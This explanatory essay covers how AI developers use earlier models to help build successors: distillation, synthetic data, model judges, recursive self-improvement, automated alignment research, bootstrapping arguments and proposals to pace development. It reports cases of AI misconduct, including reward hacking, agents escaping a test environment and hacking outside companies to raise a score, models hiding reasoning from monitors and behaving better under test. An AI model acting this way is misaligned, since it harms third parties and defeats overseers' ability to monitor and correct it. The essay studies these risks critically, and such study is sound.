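# Using earlier AI systems to help develop later, more capable ones

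## What does it mean to build one AI system with the help of another?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) routinely use existing models to help build new ones. Most of this work concerns language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece and underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An existing language model, called the *earlier system*, can write software for the later model it helps to build, called its *successor*. It can also sort or rewrite the text the successor will train on, mark the successor's answers, and look for faults in the successor before its release.

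The idea dates back to at least 1964, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the first machine more intelligent than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. AI companies today take a more piecemeal approach. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the leading companies use their own best models, often before the public has access to them, to help build better ones.

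Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives a timeline of how AI's role in development changed over five years at the company, which makes Claude. From 2021 to 2023, people there wrote the code and documents themselves. Chatbots then provided short snippets that people copied into their text editors. From 2025, coding agents (models that can use tools and take many steps in a row, whereas a chatbot only replies) wrote and edited code directly, sometimes whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. The last entry on the timeline, a model that builds and trains other models, is dated "20XX?".

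### How a language model comes into being

Developers start by gathering training data from web pages, books and computer code, then remove duplicates and junk. An earlier model can do this filtering, and it can also repair text that would otherwise be discarded. *RePro* (2025) trained small existing models to rewrite web pages for use in training, and rewarded them for raising the quality of a page while staying close to its meaning, structure and length. Such text is called *synthetic data*, which means training data that a model, instead of a person, has written, rewritten or labelled.

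Pretraining comes next and uses most of the training text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the model gave the correct next token a probability of *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to reduce this penalty over an enormous body of text. Long training runs break in many ways, so somebody has to watch them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the company's research team used its coding agent, Codex, to help monitor and debug the training run for that release.

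A pretrained model can continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes Evon, a model for Indian languages, explains that pretraining makes the model fluent, but a further stage has to teach it to follow a request, call tools, keep up a conversation and give a final answer. *Post-training* is all the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text.

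Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on examples of requests and good replies. The replies can come from people, an earlier model, or even a trial version of the model being built. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that ran preliminary reinforcement learning, collected the successful solutions, and added them to the fine-tuning data.

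*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In its classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. After "the cat sat on the", an ordinary text supplies one right answer, "mat". A teacher might assign 60 per cent to "mat", 25 per cent to "sofa" and 15 per cent to "floor". Training penalises the student for departing from any of these probabilities, so a single sentence gives it more information than the ordinary text would. In a looser form, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote.

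In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an answer to copy and receives a score. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. This requires many tasks with ways to score them, which developers call environments. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have made alone.

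A program can give the score when it can check the answer, as with arithmetic. Elsewhere the score often comes from a *model judge*, a model that scores or ranks another model's outputs. For example, *WaferSAGE* (2026) adapted an existing model to describe defects on silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and used a model judge to score the descriptions. The average score was 6.484 after supervised fine-tuning and 6.493 after subsequent reinforcement learning against a written marking scheme, a difference so small that it is hard to count as an improvement.

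Training a model on any score can lead to *reward hacking*, where the model raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A coding model rewarded for passing a set of tests may learn to write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A model scored by a judge may learn to write long, confident replies if these score well whether or not they are right.

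Testing is partly a defence against this. A *held-out test* uses data that a method's developers cannot tune it on, so it shows whether the method works beyond the data used to develop it. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) includes something close to a held-out test. In it, an AI agent has to improve a language model by choosing its training data. The agent searches a public library of datasets, inspects what it downloads, keeps a selection within a budget and fine-tunes the model on it. It then looks at the new model's scores on a proxy test, revises its rules for choosing data, picks one of the models made so far and trains again. After the last round, the researchers test both the final model and the one with the best proxy score on other benchmarks. If the model with the best proxy score does badly on those benchmarks, the agent has probably fitted its data to the proxy test.

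Developers also use models as judges at this stage, and they have to test those judges. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the human's step and the model's. The best model won 64 per cent of the time. A judge that simply preferred other Claude models would produce the same result, so the team repeated the exercise on 127 moments at which the human's next step had been strong. The models won only about 20 per cent of the time in this second test, which rules out a blanket preference for Claude, though the judge could still have a milder one.

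The last stage is release. People make the decision to release a system, but a model can do much of the work involved. During the launch of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, OpenAI had the model itself adjust the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell, while engineers used Codex to trace faults that users had run into.

### Study, labour and training signal

An earlier system plays three roles across these stages. As an example, suppose a company has released model N and is preparing model N+1.

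Before training N+1, the company examines N. It finds that N handles short programming jobs well but loses track of the task after a few hours, so it decides to collect more examples of long jobs for N+1. N does none of this work itself; people measure it and plan accordingly. Anthropic, for example, gives each model it releases the same exercise, asking it to make a piece of training code run as fast as possible without breaking it, so that the company can compare one generation with the next.

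The company then has N write the program that removes duplicates from the data, start experiments, read the error logs and draft a summary for a meeting. There is a lot of this work to hand over. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into the tasks of a research scientist, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding which ideas deserve computing time, and those of a research engineer, such as writing code, fixing bugs and keeping experiments from crashing. At the time of their workshop, AI was most useful for the engineering tasks.

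Finally, N supplies part of N+1's training signal. It writes fifty thousand sample answers for fine-tuning, labels a million web pages as good or bad, and scores N+1's attempts during reinforcement learning. N's habits can therefore pass directly into N+1's parameters.

The roles fail in different ways. If the company measures N badly, it makes a bad plan, which it can revise. If N writes faulty code, a reviewer may find the fault by reading it. A slant in fifty thousand sample answers is much harder to see, because each answer may look fine by itself. Quintin Pope, summarising a research agenda developed with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, tentatively holds that AI systems that improve data need closer supervision than those that improve algorithms. Pope argues that a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, while changes to its architecture or training algorithm have so far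 been largely neutral as to values. This seems right for architecture but is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where the choice of what to reward is part of the training procedure and plainly shapes behaviour.

In practice, one job can combine two roles. The agent in *ParetoRSI-Gym* chooses every example the model is trained on. This looks like labour because the agent writes none of the data, but any preference in its choices will pass to the model much as it would if the agent had written the examples.

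### Earlier does not mean weaker

The earlier system is usually the weaker of the two, but not always, because "earlier" refers to when a system was built rather than how capable it is. A company may finish a small model this month and use it next month to filter data for a much larger one. The small model is weaker even though it is new. Another company may distil last year's best model into a compact version for phones, in which case the earlier system is the stronger one.

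In *RePro*, researchers used both smaller and larger models to help build their rewriting model. They started from an existing model, which in one version had 4 billion parameters. Part of the rewriting model's reward came from two smaller models, with 1.5 billion and 350 million parameters. In an optional first step, GPT‑4o, a large OpenAI model, wrote 50,000 sample rewrites for it to imitate. Pope points out that in distillation, too, the teacher need not be larger than the student, and a model can even supply the targets for its own further training.

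The risks depend on whether the teacher model is stronger or weaker than the student. A student trained by a stronger model may learn only part of what the teacher can do, and may also pick up some of its faults. When a stronger model trains on labels or scores from a weaker one, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, the weaker model may fail to recognise a good answer that it could not have produced.

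### Assisted development and recursive self-improvement

Everything described so far is assisted development, in which people build a model with help from other models. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is a stronger idea. Anthropic uses the term to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* emphasizes the loop in which a system improves itself and the improved version makes further improvements, so that the gains compound.

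Companies do not keep to the strict sense of RSI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* defined it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that definition, a programmer who pasted in a useful snippet from a chatbot in 2023 was already taking part in RSI. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had more carefully distinguished "progress toward RSI" from "full RSI", and said that OpenAI did not yet know how to reach the latter safely. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) remarked on the day it appeared that RSI seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI", referring to artificial general intelligence, the company's older and equally loosely defined name for its goal.

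In the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, the Associated Press reporters Huamani and Ortutay found the same range of meanings across the industry. They quote John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who says that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. They also quote Elon Musk, who said that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated. Similarly, when OpenAI described GPT‑5.3‑Codex as "instrumental in creating itself", it meant that a team of people used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results.

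A better way to classify a given case is to ask who decides. The research group Epoch AI has a scale that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which an AI system finds a problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use with no person involved. Anthropic applied the scale to its own research in September 2026, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. It also helps to ask where the ideas came from. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT‑6 Astra, released that September. But they said some ideas for GPT‑6.2 Astra, released in November, emerged in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Codex was still assisting, but with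 a scientist's task rather than an engineer's.

A fair objection to drawing the line at autonomy is that the gains can compound without it. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a growing collection of specialised tools that researchers direct, each of which makes the next easier to build, and rejects the picture of a single machine rewriting itself. On this view, people could keep every important decision and still lose control of the pace. Autonomy and compounding are therefore separate questions, and a company that reports "progress toward RSI" may mean either.

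Developers' hopes for using AI to help build AI do not depend on the strict sense either. An *automated alignment researcher*, an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments on making models behave as intended, could be useful even while people still choose its problems and check its results. Much of the case for relying on such agents comes from *bootstrapping*, the plan to use each trusted system to help make the next, stronger one trustworthy.

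## Why rely on earlier systems, and is the argument for it sound?

AI companies have a commercial reason to use their models in development, since it speeds up the work. Safety is another reason for bootstrapping. People may be unable to work out how to control an AI system much more capable than they are, and a trustworthy AI system might help. Researchers call this problem *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

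### From amplification to automated researchers

The idea predates capable language models. Ordinary training needs someone who can either show a model the right answer or recognise one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method, *iterated amplification*, for tasks so hard that no one can do either. A person directs several copies of the model in training. To find the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, for example, the person asks the copies smaller questions about parts of the document and combines their answers. The model is then trained to predict the final answer directly. A person with several assistants can usually do a little better than one assistant alone, so the model usually has a slightly better answer to imitate. As the model improves, its copies become better assistants for the next round.

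Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split up the problems in place of a person, so the experiments didn't test whether people can break up messy real questions.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to scoring. A reward model learns from people's feedback to score another model's behaviour. In *recursive reward modelling*, the user first trains an agent, A₁, by giving feedback without help. A₁ then helps the user judge A₂, A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and so on. One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading every draft would take a person far too long, so a helper does several jobs that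 are each easier than writing a novel. It summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop, and the user grades the novel with that help.

Both proposals used AI to help train a model. By 2022 Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, wanted AI to help with the research itself. He argued that people could aim for a "minimal viable product" rather than a complete solution to alignment. This would be a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

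OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In an interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team would then ask the automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

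Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, set out a similar plan in *The Checklist* (2024). It has three periods. In the first, developers prepare. The second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins once models can replace people in any remote job, and automated researchers then do much of the remaining alignment work. By the third, when models far exceed people, the main problems must already be solved. In a 2025 series of essays on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also gave a large role to what he called "AI for AI safety", and to automated alignment research in particular.

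### What became of OpenAI's plan

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20 per cent and that the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had settled how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years or almost nothing until the last year. Leike resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

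OpenAI continued to pursue the idea after the team was disbanded. In September 2026 it reported that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In 2023 the company planned to build an alignment researcher, but it now plans to build a general AI researcher, which could make AI more capable just as readily as it could make AI safer.

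### The argument in five premises

The different versions of the plan rest on much the same argument:

1. Present methods can make an early system trustworthy enough to help.
2. That system can do useful alignment work without being far more capable than people.
3. People can check its work more easily than they could produce it.
4. Each successor is a small enough step up for trust to carry over.
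5. Developers will take the time to check.

If all five hold, people get very capable systems that they have good reason to trust. The first two are plausible for systems near the level of a human expert. The others become harder to defend as systems become more capable than people, and the last depends on how companies behave under competition.

Some critics object to the plan as a whole rather than to any one premise. They argue that a company planning to bootstrap is admitting that it cannot solve alignment itself. It faces a problem of unknown difficulty, proposes to solve it with a technique nobody has used, and accepts that failure could be catastrophic. In most engineering projects, this would be a reason to stop. One possible defence is that other companies would otherwise build the same systems with worse methods. This may be true, but it only makes bootstrapping the least bad option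 in a race, and critics complain that companies do not present it that way.

A related complaint about *The Checklist* is that it gives almost no detail about its middle period. Bowman says what researchers must have achieved by the end of that period but not how they will get there. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can list a research programme's discoveries in advance. Still, it means that the plan itself cannot be evidence that the problem is solvable, so the evidence has to come from the premises.

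### Trusting the first system

If developers do not yet know how to align AI systems, the model they use as an assistant may itself be misaligned. It could do poor research on purpose or plant a flaw in its successor.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning, one of the two main ways of training models to behave well, works well in the average case but can be brittle. It depends on the model extending what it learned to situations that training did not cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pachocki notes that the agents respected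 a ban on manipulating people into giving them access but ignored the spirit of other values that OpenAI had taught them in different settings.

He also reports that OpenAI's main method of catching such behaviour, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning, and they can do more without writing any.

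In reply, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a method that does not require developers to get alignment right at the first attempt. They would train a model, then audit it with about six largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. A misaligned model of roughly human ability would have to get past all of these checks at once to do serious harm.

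The same essay describes two weaknesses. Every time developers repeat the loop, they favour models that pass the checks, whether or not those models are aligned. Developers with a full set of excellent checks may be able to repeat the loop thousands of times before this matters, but with only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions could produce a model that evades them. The approach is also likely to fail for systems that reason about safety much better than people do.

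The July incident supports both sides. OpenAI discovered what had happened and tightened its controls, in line with the approach, but only after the agents had broken into other companies' systems. They had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which is where an automated alignment researcher would work. Leike's 2022 version of the approach required less trust. His assistant would not need the open internet, and it could be useful without revealing everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful. The first premise seems defensible for an assistant under restrictions like these, but much less so for agents with wide access to a company's systems.

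### Useful help from a near-human system

Leike supports the second premise by arguing that an AI researcher no smarter than a human expert can still work faster and try many things at once. In 2022, alignment researchers had more promising projects than people to pursue them, so a system that turned computing power into research would have relieved the shortage. Such a system could also propose a hundred ideas, or a million, and let people pick the best.

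Near-human performance does not yet make AI agents independent. OpenAI found that more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. These results suggest that the agents are useful assistants but could not take over a research programme.

A more troubling objection is that the same assistant would also speed up capabilities research. Leike conceded that most day-to-day alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so a system good at one will probably be good at the other. By the time it makes serious contributions to alignment, it may already be producing its own more capable successors. He replied that machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway. Others add that AI could speed up both kinds of research by a similar amount,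 and that a shortage of computing power might slow capabilities research first.

The speed-up may be uneven, however. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others. It is easier to measure whether a change makes training cheaper than whether a model has good values. If that pattern carries over to automated research, capabilities will benefit more than alignment unless developers deliberately correct for it.

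### Is checking really easier than producing?

Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed the third premise, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They draw a comparison with computing, where researchers widely believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. For example, finding a round trip that visits each town in a network exactly once can take known methods an exponentially long time, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. Research can be similar, since reviewers often judge papers that they could not have written.

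The comparison is less reassuring for alignment than it looks. Finding one route is enough to prove that a route exists, but "This model will not sabotage its successor" is a claim about every situation the model might meet. No single good case can prove that claim, though one bad case would refute it, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has learned rather little. Leike and colleagues partly address this by having a second agent look for problems and letting the user judge what it finds, but the user then depends on that agent being both skilled and honest.

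The user also has to check everything that matters. If the user grades a novel on its plot, grammar and characters but forgets originality, training may produce an agent that is good at plagiarism. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that one agent could list what to check while another looks for omissions.

Leike later defended the approach differently, arguing that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they cannot make use of good proposals from human researchers either. That is true, but human researchers do not produce a million proposals for a judge to choose from. Picking the one that looks best out of a million works only if proposals that look better to the judge tend to be better; otherwise, the judge ends up with the most misleading one.

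This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. *Bootstrapped Alignment* (2021) bases its whole argument on this effect. It argues that any system aligned by optimisation will go wrong under enough optimisation pressure, so developers should use a weakly aligned system, below that point, to build one that is safe by design. The post also acknowledges that developers might pass that point without realising it.

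Critics have proposed testing whether ordinary people, with AI help, can produce and judge graduate-level economics. The gap between those people and an economist would stand in for the gap between today's experts and a superhuman system. Experiments with weak-to-strong supervision also imitate that gap.

### How far does trust carry?

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next or the process could correct itself. They suggested that if developers could keep the errors within bounds, an argument for the whole chain could work like mathematical induction. Developers would show that the first agent is aligned and that each aligned agent leads to another aligned agent, and it would follow that every agent in the chain is aligned.

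The argument by induction works only if a trustworthy system is certain to produce a trustworthy successor. If the chance is instead 95 per cent at each hand-over, the chance that the system is still trustworthy after ten hand-overs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To keep it at 95 per cent after ten, each hand-over would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

The 0.95 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. The calculation also assumes that the hand-overs are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next, and that nobody repairs a failure later.

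Defenders of bootstrapping would mainly dispute the assumption that failures go unrepaired. If audits catch and fix four in five failures, the risk at each hand-over falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the chance of getting through ten hand-overs safely rises to about 0.90. Critics would answer that a faulty system may be helping with those audits, so a failure missed at the third hand-over could weaken the checks at the fourth.

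Optimists and pessimists could both dispute the assumption that hand-overs succeed or fail independently. If every hand-over relies on the same method, early successes are evidence that it works, which would make an optimist more confident about later ones. A pessimist would expect later hand-overs to be harder because people understand the systems involved less well. If the chance of success falls by one percentage point each time, from 0.99 at the first hand-over to 0.90 at the tenth, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.57. Most of the risk comes in the second half, so a good record with today's models would be weak evidence that the later hand-overs will succeed.

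The steps will not necessarily be small unless developers choose to make them so. *The Checklist* warns that the period of roughly human-level AI could end abruptly, and that developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment, or something nearly as difficult in its place, before it does. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three.

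Some safety researchers would shorten the chain instead. They would stop at systems good enough to replace top human experts but not much more capable, and make those systems trustworthy enough that people could take their advice even on questions nobody can check. They would then wait perhaps three to five years before building anything far more capable. In the meantime, AI systems could help extend this wait, for example by improving the methods governments use to track data centres and verify agreements.

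This plan has the large advantage of avoiding the riskiest hand-overs. But the systems it stops at must be more trustworthy, because following advice without checking it takes more trust than using a closely watched assistant. The plan also requires competing companies to show restraint for several years.

### Will developers take the time?

Critics of bootstrapping point out that most human researchers at AI companies work on making AI more capable, and they see little reason to expect companies to assign AI researchers differently. One reply is that even a small, fixed share of AI researchers working on alignment might be enough, since they would get more done as they became more capable. But OpenAI's broken promise to its alignment team suggests that even a fixed share can be hard to protect.

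Companies have slowed down at times, but a slowdown can be partial. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also took steps to pause training after incidents of its own, although both companies were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model. The company's figures show that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

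One reason to keep going is competition, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Another reason, and Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, is that people will need them for protection against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this circular. The argument is not strictly circular, because a trustworthy model could defend against an untrustworthy one, but it gives developers a reason to hurry at every stage. Pachocki says that the need for defence must not excuse recklessness, and that no company can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer.

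In a joint letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison recorded 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Pachocki, Sutskever and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that it asked for the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

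In September, Amodei, a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification, argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it bought even a year or two for alignment work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November he proposed a law that would make a company with a much more capable new model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

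The exemption suits bootstrapping well because it would put each new model to work on alignment before capabilities. But the waits are short. Ten hand-overs would add a total of 600 to 900 days, at most about two and a half years, which is less than some safety researchers want to spend at human level alone.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), objected that the November proposal would give a kill switch to officials whom nobody oversees, and would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so small firms would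 be exempt until they caught up.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, and that by racing to superintelligence while trying to set an example, the company encourages others to race.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether outsiders can verify any of Anthropic's voluntary measures. Only the company knew when it had originally meant to start pretraining, and it decides which research counts as safety work. To address the general problem, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will accept them. These evaluators could confirm a start date fairly easily, but policing the exemption for safety research would be harder because so much alignment research looks like ordinary AI research.

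## What can a developer learn from an earlier system when planning the next?

Even if companies slow AI development, they still have to decide what the next model should be good at, which dangers to test it for and which experiments to give computing time. They can study the model they already have and ask it for advice.

### The assistant as a test bed

Developers studied early language models before asking them for advice, because the models could give little that was useful. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to work on alignment with existing models instead of waiting for more capable ones. They gave models of different sizes a prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and measured how it changed their behaviour. The benefits grew with model size, and the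 prompt did not make the large models worse at other tasks.

For planning, the trend across model sizes was more useful than any single score. If a technique works better in each larger model, a developer has some reason to expect it to work in a larger one that nobody has trained yet. If it works worse as models grow, the developer finds out while mistakes are still easy to correct. But a test bed can only show problems the model is capable of having. A model from 2021 could flatter a user or repeat a falsehood, but it could not work alone for a day or break into a computer, so developers could not learn from it how a model with those abilities would use them.

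### How capable will the next model be?

Developers need at least a rough forecast of a successor's abilities to plan its tests and safeguards. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this step had improved by 6 points a year.

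A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models reaches 170 on 1 January 2027. The 90 per cent prediction interval for a record-setting model released on that date runs from 166 to 176, which equals more than eight months of progress at the current rate. A developer would therefore be wise to prepare for the top of the range as well as the middle.

A change of method can make the forecast badly wrong. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning gives a score of about 134 for mid-December 2024, with an upper limit of 139. OpenAI's o1, released that month, scored nearly 143, which was more than a year ahead of the old trend. Epoch AI fitted the line with hindsight, so a forecaster at the time would have had even less information.

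Other forecasts use the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks a year after that. If the length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 96 hours, more than two working weeks, by early 2027. However, a model succeeds only half the time at these lengths, so they overstate what anyone could safely leave it to do alone.

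A model can also become too capable for the existing tests to measure well. METR, the research organisation that makes these measurements, could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, managed at least 16 hours, because the model was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Planning for a successor therefore includes writing tests that the present model fails.

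### Failures that have no test yet

To predict how the next model will misbehave, developers start with the failures of the current one, because a capability forecast does not show this. Suppose users notice that model N sometimes claims to have checked its work when it has not. The developer collects examples, builds a test that recreates the situation and runs it on every trial version of N+1. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, propose a tool to automate the test-building. It would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that reliably brings out the behaviour. The test should also be hard for the model to recognise, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use.

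Tests built from old failures can miss a new version of the same fault. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, Mowshowitz complains that Claude Opus 5.5 gives way whenever he pushes back. It does this without the obvious flattery of earlier models, so he expects the usual measure of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to miss it. This is one user's impression, but Anthropic's report on the model lists related faults, such as accepting claims of authorisation it cannot verify and abandoning its stated plans.

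A worse case is a failure that was too rare or too harmless in the weaker model for anyone to write a test for it. Chen and colleagues warn that such a failure could become dangerous in a more capable successor. Suppose N occasionally tries to open a file that its user has told it to leave alone. The file is locked, so the attempt fails and nobody thinks much about it. N+1 may try no more often than N did, but be able to get past the lock.

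Rare failures are hard to find even when developers know what to look for. If a model fails once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tasks can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A popular model might do a million tasks a day, and at one failure in 10,000 it would fail about 100 times a day. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each extra trial expensive.

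Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast rare or new failures. Its input would describe how developers plan to train N+1, what they expect it to be able to do, and which failures they saw in earlier related versions. The forecaster would be trained on pairs of successive past models, using only the information available at the time of the older model to predict the failures that later turned up in the newer one. Developers could use its forecasts to decide which tests to write first, and even to remove risky data before training begins.

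The forecaster would have little training data. A company that has released ten generations has only nine pairs of consecutive generations, and the pairs resemble one another. The record also contains only the failures that somebody found, so the forecaster might learn to predict what testers usually look for. A new training method could also make its forecasts inaccurate, just as reasoning models did with forecasts of capability. Developers could check for some of these problems by hiding the most recent generation from the forecaster and seeing whether it predicts that generation's failures. Even if only two of fifty predicted failures proved real, finding them might justify the forty-eight tests that found nothing.

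### Asking a model what to try next

Models can now give advice on research, and developers have begun to measure how good it is. For an experiment on research detours, Anthropic used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. A Claude judge with access to each session's outcome compared the models' suggestions with the step the researcher took.

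Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human 51 per cent of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was winning 64 per cent of the time. With only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points either way, so only Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the human.

The models won only about 20 per cent of the time on the second set of moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, so the results depend heavily on which moments are chosen. Anthropic picked the 129 because the researcher had gone wrong in them. Suppose, as a simplification, that every research decision resembled one of the two sets. Mythos Preview would then give the better advice in more than half of all decisions only if over 68 per cent of them resembled the 129, and going wrong that often would be a very poor record for a professional researcher. Anthropic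 says that the 129 moments are not a like-for-like comparison between human and model judgement, and treats them mainly as a fixed set of hard cases for comparing one model with the next.

The judge's hindsight also skewed the comparison. The judge could see that the human's step had led nowhere, because the researcher had tried it. Nobody tried the model's suggestion, so any hidden flaw in it was never found. On the strong moves, hindsight favoured the human instead. Model judges have other biases too, and a Claude judge may share a Claude adviser's mistaken ideas about, say, why training runs crash.

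For a researcher who is already stuck, asking a model seems like an easy way to get a useful second opinion. But researchers often do not know when they are on a detour, and one who always took the model's advice would also give up many good choices.

### Measuring research taste

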